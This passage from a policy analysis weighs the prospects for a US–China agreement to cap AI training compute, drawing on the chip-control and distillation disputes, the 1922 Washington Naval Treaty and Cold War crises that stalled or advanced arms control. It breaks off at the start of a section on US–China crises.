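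Lifting the chip controls would therefore probably not be enough to get China to accept a limit, but keeping them makes a limit much harder to sell in Beijing. An equal ceiling would restrain American companies more than Chinese ones, which is nearly the opposite of containing China. Chinese officials are unlikely to see it that way while Washington keeps tightening the controls.

### The distillation dispute

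On 8 September, the day Bessent said that the Chinese would not pause, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued an advisory that accused Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models and recommended defenses to American companies (question to China's commerce ministry, in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). The Next Web reported that the advisory named six firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

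The Chinese government had already answered this charge in July, after White House officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3. The Ministry of Commerce flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University). It also argued that distillation was common in both countries, which is in tension with its denial.

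Americans who believe the accusation see China as a partner that takes what it wants and denies it, while Chinese officials think Washington treats an ordinary engineering method as theft once Chinese companies use it well. *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, a Council on Foreign Relations expert commentary, goes further and says that Beijing has little willingness to make serious AI safety commitments and keep them. Its author worked on arms control with Russia in the first Trump administration.

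But the dispute did not stop the talks. Bessent met He Lifeng twelve days after the advisory, and the presidents announced the incident channel within the week. Rivals have made agreements while spying on each other before. Distillation may weaken the American case against pacing, since developers who depend on copying American models would also slow down if American developers did, as Lifland and colleagues argue. That makes it hard for American officials to claim both that China keeps up by distilling and that it would race ahead if the United States paused.

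### Companies, investors and voters

AI companies would lose the most money from a compute limit, and they have shown that they can change policy. American technology companies objected when the Trump administration considered action against Chinese open-weight models this year, and the administration has so far taken no action. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November, opposed tighter chip controls, arguing that they would push China toward self-reliance. Roytburg reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not join the other executives' appeal for common safety rules in September.

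AI companies can hardly be the main reason the US government has not proposed a slowdown. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all endorsed one in September, and Trump refused. Leicht and Singer raise the possibility that he could use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating among themselves. But the executives have not asked for a fixed ceiling on training compute in FLOP, and on that question the industry and the president are much closer.

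A US president who wanted a limit would not have to go against public opinion, because most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In an AP-NORC poll from early October, 64% of US adults held this view, while 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) reports that a majority in both parties and in every age group said AI was developing too fast.

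The poll asked only about speed, so it does not show that voters want an agreement with China. People who fear for their jobs or their electricity bills gave the same answer as people who fear losing control of AI, and some of them would be satisfied with fewer data centers nearby. Rhodium links the Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections partly to anger over data centers and the technology lobby. That could make Congress more willing to regulate AI companies without making it more willing to support a treaty.

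### Do the ministries have the mandate and the expertise?

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes the lack of an agreement to an "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, power lies mostly with officials who can't evaluate advanced models rather than with the people who understand them.

On the American side, CAISI has the most expertise in testing but cannot stop a release, and its agreements with companies are voluntary. In April the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started, because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the center to pause publication of its evaluations. The Energy Department and its nuclear security agency are the only government bodies that regularly run classified tests on frontier models, and those tests began with nuclear and radiological risks.

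Responsibility in China is at least as scattered. The internet regulator registers chatbots, the industry ministry works on technical standards, and the state planning commission handles investment in computing. The foreign ministry can speak abroad about AI but lacks the rank and technical staff to direct the others. He Lifeng, Bessent's counterpart, oversees finance and trade, while another vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, oversees technology policy. China's nearest equivalent to CAISI is a network of research institutes, which does no testing in its own name. Asia Society expects one or two years of work to produce a mix of technical channels and small confidence-building measures rather than a single arms control treaty.

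This explains well why the September agreements are so vague, but it is a weaker explanation of why nobody has proposed a limit. Governments have often decided on a policy first and then created the agency they needed, and a ceiling in FLOP requires less skill in testing models than a limit on dangerous capabilities. Officials in Washington have also acted quickly when they wanted to. This year they used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, although no agency had a clear mandate to license AI models.

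### Is the Senate the obstacle?

Even a negotiated limit would face a serious obstacle in the Senate, where few agreements with China could win 67 votes. In September, Leicht and Singer thought Congress was unlikely to act in time even on pacing domestic AI development.

No president has submitted a compute limit to the Senate, so the Senate has not blocked one. Earlier administrations may have avoided negotiating one because they expected the Senate to reject it, but Trump's statements show that he opposes the policy itself. The prospect of a Senate defeat also does not explain why Beijing has stayed silent.

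### Do officials doubt the danger?

Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Someone who holds that view would want an incident channel but see no reason to stop training larger models.

Chinese leaders sound more worried. China's minister of state security published an essay listing six principal risks from AI on the same weekend that Amodei published his (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Castillo and Chan quote the minister's call to speed up work on a system for "preventing and managing AI security risks". But one of his six risks was a threat to the security of China's political regime. A government worried about what chatbots tell its citizens can respond with censorship and registration, which require no agreement with Washington.

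The Center for American Progress suggests that the party's concern for its own survival could eventually lead it to favor a limit, because Chinese leaders probably believe they can control their own laboratories and so have more reason to fear an uncontrollable system built by an American company in a hurry. If so, they have an interest in slowing American companies, and a mutual limit is one of the few ways to do it. Nothing they have published shows that they have drawn that conclusion.

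Doubt about the danger and fear of falling behind are hard to separate because each strengthens the other. An official who thinks a runaway AI is unlikely will see a limit mainly as an advantage for the rival, while one who thinks it likely might accept a smaller lead in exchange for safety. Together, the doubt and the fear explain most of what both governments have said. The ministries and the Senate would matter more once a president had decided to seek a limit.

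### What could the governments trade?

The most discussed bargain is "chips for safety", in which the United States would relax its export controls and China would promise stronger safety measures. Singer says that Washington should reject any such deal, as it did in 2024, and that a grand bargain to end the AI rivalry is neither realistic nor desirable. The difficulty is that China could use the chips for years but quietly drop a vague promise of stricter safety testing. The United States could reduce this risk by releasing the chips in stages, but it would still have to judge at each stage whether China had done enough.

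Washington has also given away part of what it could have traded. Trump agreed to a trade truce with Xi in October 2025 without offering any advanced chips, then allowed the H200 sales about six weeks later. The Carnegie Endowment could not identify anything he received in return. Fudan University's center on AI governance regards the resulting policy of selective approvals as a compromise between keeping the Chinese market and denying China a dependable supply of computing power. Chinese negotiators may reasonably expect commercial pressure to bring them more chips without their having to promise anything on safety.

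*The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests that the United States aim for a fixed advantage in computing power instead of the largest possible one. The United States would tie the quality of the chips it sells to the quality of the chips China can make. This policy is unilateral, but it would produce something like a ratio between the two countries' computing power, which they could later write into an agreement.

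Goldstein and Salib argue that China won't agree to be permanently second, so the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle China's AI development to get a deal that restrains both countries. The obvious tools are the controls on chips and rented computing power that Washington tightened in November. By Rhodium's figures, strict enforcement would double the American advantage in 2027 from six times to twelve, so such a threat could be substantial. The advantage could fall to five times by 2030 if Chinese factories do well, so the threat would be most effective in the next few years.

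A threat like this works only if China believes that it can avoid the punishment by agreeing. Beijing has seen American restrictions grow under presidents of both parties, and may expect them to continue whatever it signs. The United States would have to offer a credible way to relax the controls as China complied, so the plan would include much of the chips-for-safety bargain that Singer opposes. The main difference is that the United States would get a limit on Chinese training in return, which is easier to define than "stronger safety measures".

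### The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

Great powers have once agreed to limit their most important weapons by an unequal ratio. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships they could barely afford. The US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington in November 1921 by offering to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers, some of them half built, and naming the ships he wanted the others to scrap. Five countries signed a treaty setting the ratio the following February.

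The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited every new battleship to 35,000 tons and capped each navy's total tonnage, in a ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan. Dividing a navy's total by 35,000 gives the number of full-sized ships it could eventually have.

| Country | Total tonnage | Ships of 35,000 tons |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 15 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 15 |
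| Japan | 315,000 | 9 |
| France | 175,000 | 5 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 5 |

An AI agreement could follow the model of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of each ship and each country's total tonnage. It could cap the computing power used in each training run and each country's total computing power. Japan's tonnage limit was 60% of the American one, while China's computing limit, at the current ratio of chips, would be about 14%.

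Japan had asked for 70%. Its chief delegate, the navy minister Katō Tomosaburō, accepted less because he thought Japan would do worse in an open race against American industry. The navy already took nearly a third of the national budget. He also won a promise from the United States and Britain not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which left Japan the strongest power in its own waters. American negotiators knew how far they could push him because their codebreakers had read his instructions from Tokyo. The US Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 1.

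A country that is behind can sign an agreement that puts it in second place if it expects to fall further behind otherwise and gets something it values in return. Chinese leaders do not seem to expect to fall further behind. Relaxed export controls are the most obvious counterpart to the fortification clause, but many Americans reject that trade. The countries in the 1921 naval talks also wanted to save public money, whereas private investors pay for most American AI development and are eager to spend more.

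The treaty stopped the battleship race for more than a decade, but it did not limit the number of cruisers of up to 10,000 tons, and the navies competed in building those until a second treaty limited them in 1930. Many Japanese officers saw the ratio as a humiliation. After Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted the 1930 terms over the navy's objections, an ultranationalist shot him, and he died the next year. In December 1934, with the military increasingly in control of policy, Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the treaty. The limits stopped applying to it at the end of 1936, and in 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of roughly 64,000 tons.

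A notice period would protect the other side much less in AI than it did in the 1930s, when two years was a useful warning because a battleship like the *Yamato* took four years to complete. If a government left a compute agreement with its chips still in place, its companies could start a banned training run the same day, and a data center the size of Colossus 2 could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in under two days.

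## When did crises advance US–Soviet arms control, and when did they stop it?

A security crisis is one of the few things that could quickly change Washington's and Beijing's positions on a compute limit, because cost is not pushing them toward one as it pushed the naval powers in 1921. Past crises had very different effects on arms talks between Washington and Moscow. Of the seven cases below, only the Cuban missile crisis led to a treaty within a year. Most of the others stopped or delayed progress for months or years, although limits that both sides had already accepted sometimes survived.

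### The U-2 shootdown, 1960

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in Geneva in October 1958. They stopped testing during the talks but had no agreed way to verify the moratorium. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a history with declassified American documents, describes how the negotiators narrowed their differences in spring 1960. The planned treaty would ban all tests except small underground ones, which the three countries would suspend separately. The negotiators left their leaders to settle how many inspections each country would accept and how long the suspension would last at a summit in Paris that May.

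On 1 May 1960, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over the Soviet Union. US officials claimed that a weather plane had strayed off course, but President Dwight Eisenhower then had to admit to the spy flights. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, demanded an apology at the Paris summit, which collapsed after he did not get one. The historian George Herring, quoted in Dickinson College's *U2 Affair* (2020), concluded that the affair ended any chance of substantive negotiations before the American election in November.

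The Geneva talks and the moratorium continued, but the leaders of the two countries did not meet again until June 1961, when John F. Kennedy was president. The U-2 incident also contributed to the collapse of wider disarmament talks, according to Congressional Quarterly's *U-2 Incident Wrecks Paris Summit Meeting*.

It is less certain that the crisis prevented a test ban. Time's *Foreign News* reported that the negotiators were close to an agreement just before the summit. But they had not settled the number of inspections, and their governments tried for the next three years without agreeing on one.

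### Berlin and the end of the test moratorium, 1961

On 30 August 1961, 17 days after East Germany began to seal off West Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It exploded the first bomb two days later. The United States recalled its negotiator from Geneva, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* in the US State Department's published diplomatic record. The United States resumed underground tests in mid-September.

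The Geneva talks stopped for about 11 weeks and resumed in late November, after the UN General Assembly had called for a treaty. But the two sides were now further apart, because Moscow had withdrawn its earlier offer of a few inspections and wanted each country to rely on its own instruments to detect tests. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, nearly as many as they and Britain had tested from 1953 to 1958.

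In September 1961, American intelligence agencies assessed why the Soviet Union had resumed nuclear testing. In the Office of the Historian's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate*, they thought that Soviet commanders wanted tests mainly to develop missile defenses, and that workers had been preparing the test site for many months. They also thought Western firmness over Berlin had "almost certainly played a major role" in the timing. They dated the decision to late July, before the Berlin Wall went up, and a fuller text, *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61, September 7*, says that Moscow had visibly lost interest in a test ban by early spring. Berlin therefore probably explains the timing of the Soviet tests better than the motive for them.

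The Pentagon and the US weapons laboratories also opposed the moratorium and pressed for new tests. Some of them argued that the Soviet Union could be testing secretly underground. Moscow eventually broke the moratorium openly, so better verification would not have preserved it. It might, however, have revealed the preparations at the test site that allowed the Soviet Union to explode a bomb two days after announcing that it would resume testing.

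### Cuba, the hotline and the partial test ban, 1962–63

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. For 13 days the two countries were close to nuclear war, until Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. One of his letters took almost 12 hours to reach Washington in full. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, mainly to prevent such delays.

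The Cuban missile crisis made both governments more interested in a test ban, according to Burr and Montford. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, goes further, saying that Kennedy and Khrushchev realized how urgently they had to slow the arms race. But they still could not agree on inspections. Until the late spring of 1963, more than six months after the crisis, Khrushchev also rejected a narrower treaty that would have permitted underground tests.

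After exchanging secret messages with Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, Khrushchev accepted a proposal to bring senior envoys to Moscow. On 10 June Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech at American University in Washington and promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. On 2 July Khrushchev stopped insisting on a comprehensive ban, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. The envoys met on 15 July and finished the text ten days later. The three governments signed it on 5 August.

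The negotiators could work this fast because much of the treaty already existed. The United States had proposed a similar partial ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962. The ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty LTBT* (2016), a collection of interviews with American diplomats, attributes the speed of the Moscow talks to nearly a decade of deliberations.

Cuba added urgency to the negotiation, but Kennedy and Khrushchev already had other reasons to pursue it. Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and he worried most about China. Khrushchev wanted to isolate China, with which he had quarreled, and to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons. Radioactive fallout had also alarmed people around the world since a 1954 American test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

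### Why did the 1963 ban leave out underground tests?

An explosion in the atmosphere releases radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far away. An underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does. In the summer of 1958, experts from East and West estimated that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. Someone would often have to visit the site to find out whether a suspicious tremor was a test.

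American scientists soon questioned this estimate. Data from underground tests in Nevada that autumn seemed to show that many more earthquakes looked like small explosions than the experts had assumed. But the US Air Force office that analyzed the data had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Its work was so secret that no one discovered the mistake for several years.

In the early 1960s American officials usually asked for 20 inspections a year, enough to investigate a fifth of the unidentified tremors they expected on Soviet territory. Later they thought eight to ten would deter cheating. Kennedy was willing to consider as few as five, but Khrushchev never offered more than three.

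Suppose 100 unidentified tremors occur each year, five of them are secret tests, and inspectors randomly choose which sites to visit.

| Inspections a year | Chance of visiting at least one secret test |
|---|---|
| 20 (the usual American figure) | 68% |
| 7 (the American request in early 1963) | 31% |
| 3 (the highest Soviet offer) | 14% |
| 3, if better instruments leave only 50 unidentified tremors | 28% |

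Spies and satellites would have improved these odds by telling inspectors where to look. Even in this rough calculation, which leaves them out, halving the number of unexplained tremors helps about as much as doubling the number of inspections. The air force's mistake therefore made the Soviet offer look worse than it was.

Eisenhower hoped inspections would open Soviet society to "qualified observers", but Khrushchev told the British ambassador that the West was trying to bring in spies. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The visits that would have reassured Washington would also have exposed Soviet weakness, which is the difficulty Coe and Vaynman's theory describes.

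The negotiators left out underground tests, which "eliminated the need for the on-site inspections" that worried Moscow, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. This also left both countries free to keep developing weapons. The American military chiefs supported the treaty only after the White House met their conditions on further testing and better monitoring, and the Senate then approved it by 80 votes to 19. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty made the arms race easier in one respect, because underground testing became routine. If governments banned only the training runs they could detect from outside, other runs could similarly continue.

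### Czechoslovakia and the delayed SALT talks, 1968–69

In 1967, President Lyndon Johnson began pressing Moscow for what became the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which would cover long-range nuclear missiles and defenses against them. Soviet leaders held back for over a year, partly because of the Vietnam War. Premier Alexei Kosygin agreed in June 1968, and on 20 August he proposed that delegations meet in Geneva on 30 September. Johnson planned to announce on 21 August that he would attend a summit.

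That night Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia, whose communist government had been relaxing censorship and police control. Johnson canceled the announcement. He had expected any drastic action there to derail the talks "at least for a time", according to his memoirs, quoted in CAFE's *A Shattering Moment*. The Press' *U.S. CAUTIOUS ON SOVIET INVASION* (1968) reported that a White House spokesman said Johnson had not used the hotline.

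The talks opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969, more than 13 months late. The invasion of Czechoslovakia explains only part of this delay. By September 1968 Johnson was asking about a summit again, and in mid-November his national security adviser, Walt Rostow, judged that Moscow was "clearly ready to go", according to the Office of the Historian. Charles Bohlen, a senior diplomat and Soviet specialist, warned that a meeting would look like acceptance of the invasion. But the president-elect, Richard Nixon, ended the plan by telling Moscow that he seriously objected to a summit, because he wanted to conduct the negotiations himself.

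The Russian historian Pupyshev also blames both the invasion of Czechoslovakia and the American election in *Lyndon B. Johnson's 1968 Failed Visit to the USSR*. The delay may have done harm. In August 1968 the United States began testing missiles that could each send several warheads to separate targets, and it deployed the first in 1970. The agreements Nixon signed in 1972 did not limit the number of warheads on a missile.

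### Afghanistan and the SALT II treaty, 1979–86

In June 1979, President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed a second agreement, SALT II, which capped each country's long-range missiles and bombers. The Soviet Union would have had to give up about 270 of them, while American forces were already below the limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks II (SALT II)*. The Senate had not yet voted on the treaty when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December.

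On 3 January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on the SALT II treaty. He still believed that the treaty served American security, but the invasion had made debate "inappropriate at this time", according to a White House statement (1980). The Senate never took the treaty up again.

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan may have stopped a treaty, SALT II, that was already failing in the Senate. Even before the crises in Iran and Afghanistan, informal polls of undecided senators had shown a serious possibility of defeat, according to a press report preserved by the CIA. Ronald Reagan, then a presidential candidate, said that Afghanistan had given Carter a convenient way to avoid losing the vote.

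Both governments nevertheless said they would keep to the treaty's limits. Reagan had opposed the treaty, but as president he promised in May 1982 not to undercut it, as *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* records. The Soviet Union did not make the cuts the treaty required, and the Reagan administration accused it of other violations, but neither side expanded its forces far beyond the limits. In May 1986 Reagan announced that he would no longer follow them, and that November the United States exceeded one by fitting another bomber with cruise missiles. The treaty would have expired at the end of 1985, so the two countries largely observed it for longer than it was meant to last, even though it was never ratified.

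The United States gave up little by keeping to the limits, and each government could use satellites to count the other's missile silos, submarines and bombers. The two governments also resumed talks, although Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan until 1989. They held preliminary discussions on missiles in Europe in October 1980 and began formal negotiations in November 1981. NATO's plan to deploy new American missiles in Europe gave Moscow a strong reason to negotiate.

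### The Korean airliner, Able Archer and the missile talks, 1983–87

The intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) negotiations concerned missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union had deployed SS-20 missiles that could reach Western Europe, and NATO intended to deploy American Pershing II and cruise missiles in late 1983 unless the negotiators found a solution. Parallel talks, called START, dealt with long-range weapons.

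On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. The US secretary of state, George Shultz, still met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, in Madrid a few days later, and condemned the attack there. The missile talks also continued. Time's *A Soviet Walkout* reported that at the end of October the Soviet negotiator told his American counterpart about a new offer to cut the SS-20s aimed at Western Europe from 243 to about 140 if NATO canceled its own missile deployment.

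The Soviet delegation had kept negotiating after the airliner disaster, but it walked out on 23 November after the West German parliament approved deployment of the weapons under negotiation. Moscow had threatened to leave and would have lost credibility by staying, according to American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Arms control chronology* records that the START talks stopped on 8 December with no date set for another session.

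Between the two events, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters practiced procedures for using nuclear weapons. Some Soviet officials may have feared it was cover for a real attack. The Soviet military put parts of at least two air armies on alert, moved nuclear weapons to their units by helicopter and grounded most aircraft for a week. An official history published by the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, found no sign that American leaders received a full account of these alerts at the time.

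In 1984 American intelligence agencies judged that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent war. The agencies dismissed Soviet statements to the contrary as propaganda. A presidential advisory board reviewed the evidence in 1990 and thought the fear might have been real, but could not tell how strong it was.

No document shows that the Able Archer scare brought Reagan back to negotiation. He did write in his diary on 18 November 1983 that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington should reassure them, and two months later he gave a conciliatory speech. But the appendix to the same history, also at the National Security Archive, reports that Robert McFarlane, who had been his national security adviser, said in 1988 that the war scare had not caused the change. By McFarlane's account, Reagan had always planned to build up American strength in his first term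 and resume diplomacy in his second, though McFarlane had some interest in making the policy look deliberate.

The talks resumed in March 1985, almost 16 months after the walkout. Soviet officials had vowed not to return unless NATO withdrew its missiles, according to Time's *Moscow's Hard Line*. They returned with the missiles still in place, but the two sides had agreed to discuss space weapons as well. Moscow wanted to stop the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for missile defenses, some of them based in space.

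Mikhail Gorbachev took power just before the new talks began. According to an encyclopedia article, *Arms Control*, he was much more willing than his predecessors to accept outside monitoring, and he let American scientists place seismic instruments near Soviet nuclear test sites. In December 1987 he and Reagan signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated the SS-20s, the Pershing IIs and the ground-launched cruise missiles. Inspectors from each country could visit the other's missile bases and watch the gates of a missile factory.

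### Ukraine and the end of New START, 2022–26

The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. In 2021, the two governments used the only extension it permitted, which moved its expiry to 5 February 2026 (Arms Control Association, *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*). They had also started talks to prepare for a successor.

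Washington suspended arms control talks with Moscow when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Inspections under New START had already stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to let them restart in August 2022. That November the Biden administration was still trying to revive talks on the treaty. *New New START or New Finish?* (Lewis and Stein, 2022) discussed how hard it would be for the United States to send inspectors while trying to deter Russia from using nuclear or chemical weapons in Ukraine. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty but promised to keep to its numerical limits.

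That promise could be only partly verified, because satellite photos can show a missile silo but not how many warheads are on the missile inside. The US government assessed in January 2025 that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit during 2024, according to *Responding to Putin's Proposal to Extend New START*, from CISAC, a research center at Stanford University.

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for one more year after the treaty expired, if the United States did too. Trump first called this a good idea but never formally replied. On the day the treaty expired, he said he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). His officials complained that New START left out Russia's short-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. China declined to join talks on nuclear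 disarmament. Russia's foreign minister said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

By late September the replacement talks had still not begun, and the Kremlin said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). In November Trump, Xi and Putin promised in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They gave no timetable and did not mention negotiations on arms reductions, according to Reuters (*Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

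The war in Ukraine took up most of the time the two governments had to negotiate a successor. But it does not explain why Trump let the offer of informal limits lapse, since he was on much better terms with Putin than Biden had been.

### The cases side by side

| Crisis | What was under negotiation | How long talks stopped | What brought them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-2 (1960) | Test ban, with small underground tests handled separately | Geneva talks continued, but no summit for 13 months | A new American president |
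| Berlin (1961) | Comprehensive test ban | About 11 weeks | International pressure for a treaty |
| Cuba (1962) | Comprehensive test ban | No long break, and a partial ban within ten months | Fear of war, rivalry with China and the decision to leave out underground tests |
| Czechoslovakia (1968) | Opening of the SALT talks | More than 13 months after the planned start | Nixon was ready to negotiate on his own terms |
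| Afghanistan (1979) | Senate approval of SALT II | Ten months until preliminary talks on missiles in Europe | NATO's planned missiles |
| Airliner, Able Archer and NATO missiles (1983) | INF and START | Almost 16 months | Soviet concern about American missile defenses |
| Ukraine (2022) | Inspections under New START and a successor treaty | Nearly five years so far | Formal talks have not resumed |

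### Did a shared danger help?

The Cuban missile crisis differs from the other cases because both leaders had come close to a war that neither wanted. After the U-2 flight, the attack on the Korean airliner, and the invasions of Czechoslovakia, Afghanistan and Ukraine, one side could accuse the other of wrongdoing. A leader who kept negotiating risked seeming to excuse it, as Bohlen warned Johnson.

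Talks can continue even when one government blames the other for a crisis. Shultz met Gromyko within days of the airliner attack, and the 1980 discussions on European missiles began during the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan. In October 1962, Washington blamed the secret Soviet missiles and Moscow blamed American threats against Cuba. Calling that crisis a "shared" danger may partly reflect the knowledge that a treaty followed. A near disaster can push two governments to cooperate only if both learn of it and believe it. Able Archer may have been a shared danger too, but the American side knew too little about it to be frightened.

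### Did it help to have talks under way?

Negotiators were already meeting regularly before the U-2 incident, the Berlin crisis and the 1983 walkout, but each still set them back by months or years. Earlier work did make agreement much faster once leaders wanted it. The envoys of 1963 needed less than two weeks to reach agreement because their predecessors had spent years on the subject. The INF Treaty likewise drew on Reagan's 1981 proposal to eliminate the missiles altogether.

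### What did leaders have at stake?

Leaders' interests and constraints beyond the crisis itself help to explain every case. Khrushchev wanted to test new weapons in 1961 and to isolate China in 1963. Nixon wanted credit for his own talks, Carter lacked the Senate votes for SALT II, and Soviet leaders had to carry out their public threat to leave the talks in 1983.

An explanation that fits every case is suspect, because a historian who knows the outcome can nearly always find a motive for it. This one is more convincing where people recorded the motive beforehand, as pollsters did with SALT II. The Vietnam War is another test. Moscow kept relations almost frozen in 1966 but still negotiated the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit. The American ambassador thought the Soviet Union negotiated the treaty because it could not afford an arms race in space.

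### Did it matter whether compliance could be checked from outside?

Outside monitoring is a much better explanation for which limits governments accepted and kept than for when they negotiated. The partial test ban covered explosions that other countries could detect, and SALT II limited weapons that satellites could count. Underground tests, which were harder to detect, stayed legal, and doubts about New START centered on warheads that satellites could not see.

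The INF Treaty shows that a government can also agree to let inspectors in. Mobile missiles are easy to hide, so the treaty depended on inspections that earlier Soviet leaders would probably have refused. The Soviet Union agreed to them more than three years after the crises of 1983, and only after its leadership had changed.

The cases suggest that two frightened governments would first agree to limit what they could already monitor, such as the largest data centers, even if that left out much of the danger.

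### Did crises teach restraint?

Joseph Nye, a political scientist at Harvard, argued in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (1987) that the two rivals gradually learned about nuclear weapons and built some shared rules on what they learned. He distinguished simple learning, in which a government finds better means to the same ends, from complex learning, in which it reconsiders the ends themselves. He looked at five areas: the destructive power of the weapons, problems of controlling them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race and the structure of each side's forces. Nye says in the abstract that how much the two sides learned varied by area, and that rules could encourage learning as well as result from it.

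The hotline is a good example of simple learning about crisis control. Both governments had seen how slowly messages traveled in October 1962, and they agreed on a hotline within eight months, without either having to give up a weapon. The test ban is a harder case, because the Soviet Union had been calling for one since the mid-1950s and Khrushchev could have wanted it without learning anything from the missile crisis. *Back from the Brink* (Weil 2011), an undergraduate thesis at Emory University, compares theories of learning with other explanations of Khrushchev's behavior, including the nuclear balance, the quarrel with China and Soviet domestic politics. All three were changing around the time of the crisis, which makes its influence very hard to isolate.

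A crisis can also make leaders determined to catch up with a rival's weapons, even as they fear war. After the Cuban missile crisis, a senior Soviet diplomat told an American official that his country would never let itself be treated that way again. Over the following decade, the Soviet Union built enough long-range missiles to match the United States.

Other scholars put less weight on crises and more on competition. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), an article about the end of the Cold War, argues that both sides used ideas of strategic stability to advance competing arms control agendas. On this view, a government signs an agreement when it restrains the rival more than itself or helps it respond to public criticism at home. The article mentions a backlash in the early 1980s against Reagan's buildup and his approach to arms control, which gave his administration a political reason to negotiate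 whether or not it feared an accidental war.

Nye's account seems to best explain measures that help governments avoid accidents, while the competitive account seems to best explain limits on major weapons. A compute limit would be more like a weapons limit, because it would restrict something both governments consider a source of power. The incident channel is more like the hotline, which was meant to help governments avoid accidents.

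### How far can seven cases be trusted?

These cases are famous partly because the crises changed the course of the talks, so they exaggerate how often that happens. In May 1972 the United States mined the harbor of Haiphong in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, and damaged Soviet ships. Brezhnev still received Nixon in Moscow two weeks later, and they signed the first SALT agreements. In October 1973 the United States put its nuclear forces on higher alert during a war in the Middle East, and the SALT negotiations continued. Arms control would look more resilient if the list included more crises like these two.

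The seven cases are also not independent. The U-2, Berlin and Cuban crises each interrupted or advanced the same test-ban negotiation, and Khrushchev led the Soviet side throughout. Only the Cuban crisis was followed by a quick agreement, so anything unusual about 1962–63, including the personalities of the two leaders, could look like the reason for success. Four rival explanations could account for that one result, and several of them applied at once.

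Most of the detailed evidence comes from American archives. Historians can read what officials in Washington thought Khrushchev wanted in 1961, but they have fewer records of what he told his colleagues. Nobody can know whether the negotiators in Paris would have agreed on inspections if the Soviet Union had not shot down the U-2, or whether the Senate would have approved SALT II if Soviet troops had stayed out of Afghanistan.

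## Do crises halt US–China talks, and what would an AI incident do?

Crises have repeatedly closed official channels between Washington and Beijing, for periods of four months to more than two years. Military contacts and arms control talks have suffered most. *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (Kan 2014), a history written for Congress, records the earlier closures almost day by day. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland 2026) examines why the two countries' crisis phone lines so often go unanswered.

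| Crisis | Who closed what | How long | What came before the reopening |
|---|---|---|---|
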